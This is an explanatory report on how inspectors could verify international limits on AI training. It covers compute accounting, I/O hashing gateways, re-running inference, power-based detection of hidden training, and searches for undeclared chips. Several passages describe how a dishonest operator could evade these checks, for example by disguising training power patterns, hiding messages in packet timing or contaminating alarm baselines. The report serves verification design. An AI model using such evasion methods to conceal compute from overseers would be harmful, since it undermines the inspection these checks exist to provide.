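Most AI chips will not have new security hardware before about 2030, so any earlier agreement between rival countries would need checks that work from outside the chip. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size. Each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would let foreign inspectors read its models, data or code. Inspectors would have to work out what the chips had done without seeing any of these or relying on the operator's account.

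Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into parts, three of which concern the chips:

- confirming that the work an operator declares is what its chips ran
- ruling out hidden work on chips that inspectors know about
- finding chips that nobody has declared

A country that deceives inspectors on any one of these could break the agreement. If inspectors manage all three, they can test the declared models and data against the agreed rules.

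### Layers of checks

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and proposed six layers of checks for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip ran | Inspectors must trust the chip's maker, and older chips may need replacing |
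| Network taps | Copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Measure power use to estimate how much computation took place | Inspectors also need trusted computers to re-run samples |
| Whistleblower programmes | Protect and reward staff who report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
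| Interviews | Question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Use spies and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

If three layers each independently missed half of all violations, one in eight would escape all three. The layers that rely on people could start soon, but operators could probably evade the technical ones until researchers solve a long list of problems.

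*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what every chip did, inspectors verify samples of the register, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s provides 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's legal threshold, takes about 7 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. To rule out such a run, the operator would have to account for about 97% of the cluster's chip-hours.

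Inspectors could also slow the connections between groups of chips, as in RAND's "fixed set" proposal, but with external network equipment instead of changes to the chips. Training methods in which the groups rarely communicate would make this version less effective too. Scher and Thiergart think most technical mechanisms need years of development. In the meantime, inspectors with enough access could count chips in person and install cameras to check that none are removed.

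### One check from start to finish

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would be part of a check with five steps:

1. Log: the operator stores a copy of all data that enters or leaves, such as users' requests and the model's answers.
2. Commit: the gateway calculates a hash of each record (a digest like the one used in attestation) and sends it to the inspectors. The inspectors can't read the data from it, and the operator can't later substitute different data.
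3. Sample: the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random.
4. Re-run: the operator delivers the matching data to a secure facility, where trusted computers check it against the hashes and repeat the calculation with the declared model.
5. Compare: the facility compares the new outputs with the logged ones and reports whether they match, without showing the data to the inspectors.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them,

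chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Inspectors who check 3,200 randomly chosen records have a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are. If only one in a million is false, the chance drops to 0.3%. Sampling is therefore effective against large-scale cheating but unlikely to find a single forbidden message.

The operator of a data centre that sends out a million tokens a second would have to store about 17 terabytes a day, because services that stream answers to users add about 200 bytes of packaging to each token.

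Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive splitter copies the light in the fibre that leads to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. The operator might try to hide messages in the timing of data packets or in spare numbers in their headers, so the gateway changes the timing and replaces those numbers with random ones. The two sides generate the random numbers together so that neither can choose them.

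The gateway makes it hard to send the results of hidden training out over the network, but it doesn't stop the training inside the building. Nobody has built it yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Inspectors can check training in a similar way. In proof-of-learning, a method Ansari describes, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it used between saves. Inspectors then replay a few segments and check whether they arrive at the same weights. Replaying 1% of a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 1,600 H100s for 90 days, so the trusted facility would itself be a sizeable data centre.

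### Why honest results may not match

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, the sum rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many users' requests it processes together. An auditor who re-runs a correct computation may therefore not get exactly the same result (*Hawkeye*, 2026).

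Inspectors who rerun a computation could accept small differences in the results, but a dishonest operator could use that tolerance to hide messages in a model's outputs or to run altered software. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a way to avoid this for inference. Results were identical to the last bit when the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of work among chips stayed the same. The exceptions were a few programs for compressed models, because these programs add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Most of the conditions rarely change, so operators mainly need to add the batch size at each step to their logs. Cankaya also wrote software that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, so inspectors may not need the same chips as the operator.

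Re-running a model does not always give exactly the same output. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), only 16 of 20 repeated runs on a GPU gave the same tokens as the first. The paper tests an alternative to re-running, a cryptographic proof that the declared model produced the answer. For a single inference with Llama 2 70B, generating a record of the computation and proving a sample of it took 13.9 hours, while checking the proof took 46 seconds. Producing the proof is far too slow for a busy service, but inspectors could use the method to check an occasional answer.

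A statistical comparison takes much less computation. Models normally pick each token partly at random, but if the operator and the inspectors run the same model with the same random seed, they should nearly always pick the same tokens. *DiFR* (2025) used this method to distinguish a model secretly compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Training is harder to check because small differences can grow from one step to the next. *OVIG* (2026) concludes that exact replay is difficult in training systems optimised for speed.

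### Telling training from inference

Re-running samples confirms declared work but can't find work the operator didn't declare. To detect undeclared training, inspectors could look for its power swings, which often repeat about once a second. Power also drops briefly when the chips update the weights, while inference has no such regular pattern.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already report, such as temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU and tried 20 families of disguise, retraining the classifier after each round. It caught nearly all disguised training on several GPUs, but only 43–87% of runs by attackers who had studied an earlier version. A dishonest operator could also fake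 the readings unless the chip protected them.

A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 other programs, and 680 recordings of disguised training. Training was hardest to detect when it was mixed with inference and changed only a small add-on to the model. Their classifier caught 48–88% of this training, and adding a rule to detect the power drop during updates raised that to at least 98%. All the disguises slowed training, by 28–69%.

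Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, describes a system that learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. On one H200 running a small model of 168 million parameters, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, with a typical delay of 3 seconds. The system is vulnerable if training contaminates the recordings of honest work used to set its alarm threshold. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings made it miss one form of hidden training completely, with no sign that anything was wrong.

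The evidence for whole data centres comes from simulation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) modelled a facility's total power draw and looked for the regular pattern that training produces, using a meter that reads at least twice a second.

| Experiment (2026) | Scale | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, June | 1–8 real GPUs | 98.2% accuracy | 3.06% |
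| Gargiulo and Kulp, September | One real GPU | 97% accuracy | Included in the 3% of errors |
| Kimpson and colleagues, October | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of undisguised training | 1% of five-minute periods |
| Kimpson, November | One real GPU | At least 99.9% of five-second periods | One in 8.8 hours |

Small false alarm rates become a serious problem at scale. If 100,000 chips each had a probe that gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The 8.8-hour figure comes from a test in which the H200 was idle most of the time, so the true rate on busy chips could be higher or lower. A single meter for the whole site would be easier to manage, producing about three false alarms a day if they occurred in 1% of five-minute periods.

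Combining a day of readings makes disguised training easier to detect. In the simulation, the best disguise varied the amount of work in each training step and hid up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87% of these runs, with false alarms in one honest run per thousand. In small training tests, the disguise required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result.

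However, the simulation assumes that nothing smooths the chips' power swings before they reach the meter. Inspectors would probably need meters between the chips and any batteries, and might have to restrict the dummy calculations that operators can run to keep power use steady.

### How much work a power meter can miss

Power readings are much more useful for recognising training than for measuring how much computation took place. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values involved and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator could declare work that normally takes a lot of energy, run it more efficiently, and use the saved energy for hidden work.

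*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much work could be hidden from a power meter on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, an inspector with a perfect meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chips' full capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. One test schedule hid work equal to at least 41% of capacity while using the same energy as the declared work alone.

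The limit fell to 5.9% when inspectors could re-run the declared work under the strictest conditions the study considered. Even 5.9% may be too much for a large site. If the same share applied to 100,000 H100s, an operator could hide about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, more than four times the EU threshold. Inspectors would therefore need evidence from other sources, such as network taps or whistleblowers.

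### Finding undeclared chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that finding hidden chips is the part most likely to fail as the limits get stricter. Satellites can reliably spot AI data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, by their large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container. If the owner actively hides a site, inspectors can't rule out even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. In a year at 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than the threshold in California's law.

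Records help inspectors find AI chips but are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced about 78% of the world's AI chips to the companies that own them, but located only 15% in specific facilities. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

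Electricity use can reveal much smaller sites than satellites can. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) studied groups of 16 H100s, the largest that one draft treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, such a group draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. That is too much to hide in a house, and a business with such a steady load would also stand out. Utilities already do similar work. In British Columbia, BC Hydro cut illegal cannabis farms' electricity theft by over 80%, and each farm used about as much power as 16 H100s.

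Hiding the chips inside a larger business would work better. Parshall assumes that the host business must use at least five times as much power as the chips. In many scenarios, inspectors would need to make roughly 30,000 visits a year, about as many as US workplace safety inspectors make. Spreading a training run over more sites makes each one smaller but gives inspectors more chances to find one. A run of 10^27 FLOP over two years needs about 20,000 H100s, or 1,250 groups of 16. Inspectors choosing sites at random would need to visit only 0.24% of possible sites for a 95% chance of finding at least one group. The study leaves out sites that generate their own power, which a government trying to cheat could build.

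### Research that needs few chips

Limits on training runs would not stop people from inventing better algorithms. About half of the recent techniques in one study needed no more than eight H100s, and Scher (2026) knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. His paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on some kinds of research, many of which involve watching people instead of chips.

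Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people, perhaps only thousands, have the skills to advance leading AI models. Governments could station auditors at the main companies, much as the US nuclear regulator has kept inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. They could also pay whistleblowers, as the US financial regulator does. It gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

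These methods will work less well if AI systems take over the research, because people can copy a model and run it in secret. Inspectors could monitor AI systems more closely than human researchers without the same privacy objections, but only on chips they know about. The large experiments that some techniques need would still be easier to find.

### What governments have agreed to

No international agreement yet lets one country check how another uses its AI chips. The draft treaties with detailed limits come from researchers and campaigners. Existing laws on training compute apply only within one country or the EU. Arms control offers a model for stronger checks, but countries may not use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections of any site in another member country, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so.

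Britain wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI while it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims for the compact: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good. The plan does not mention limits on training or inspections of chips. The government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

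Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Mistrust between the two countries is a large obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues quote US Vice President JD Vance, who said in 2025 that he didn't know whether the United States would pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Governments could discuss checks on data centres there if they decide that independent experts need to see more than developers choose to show them.
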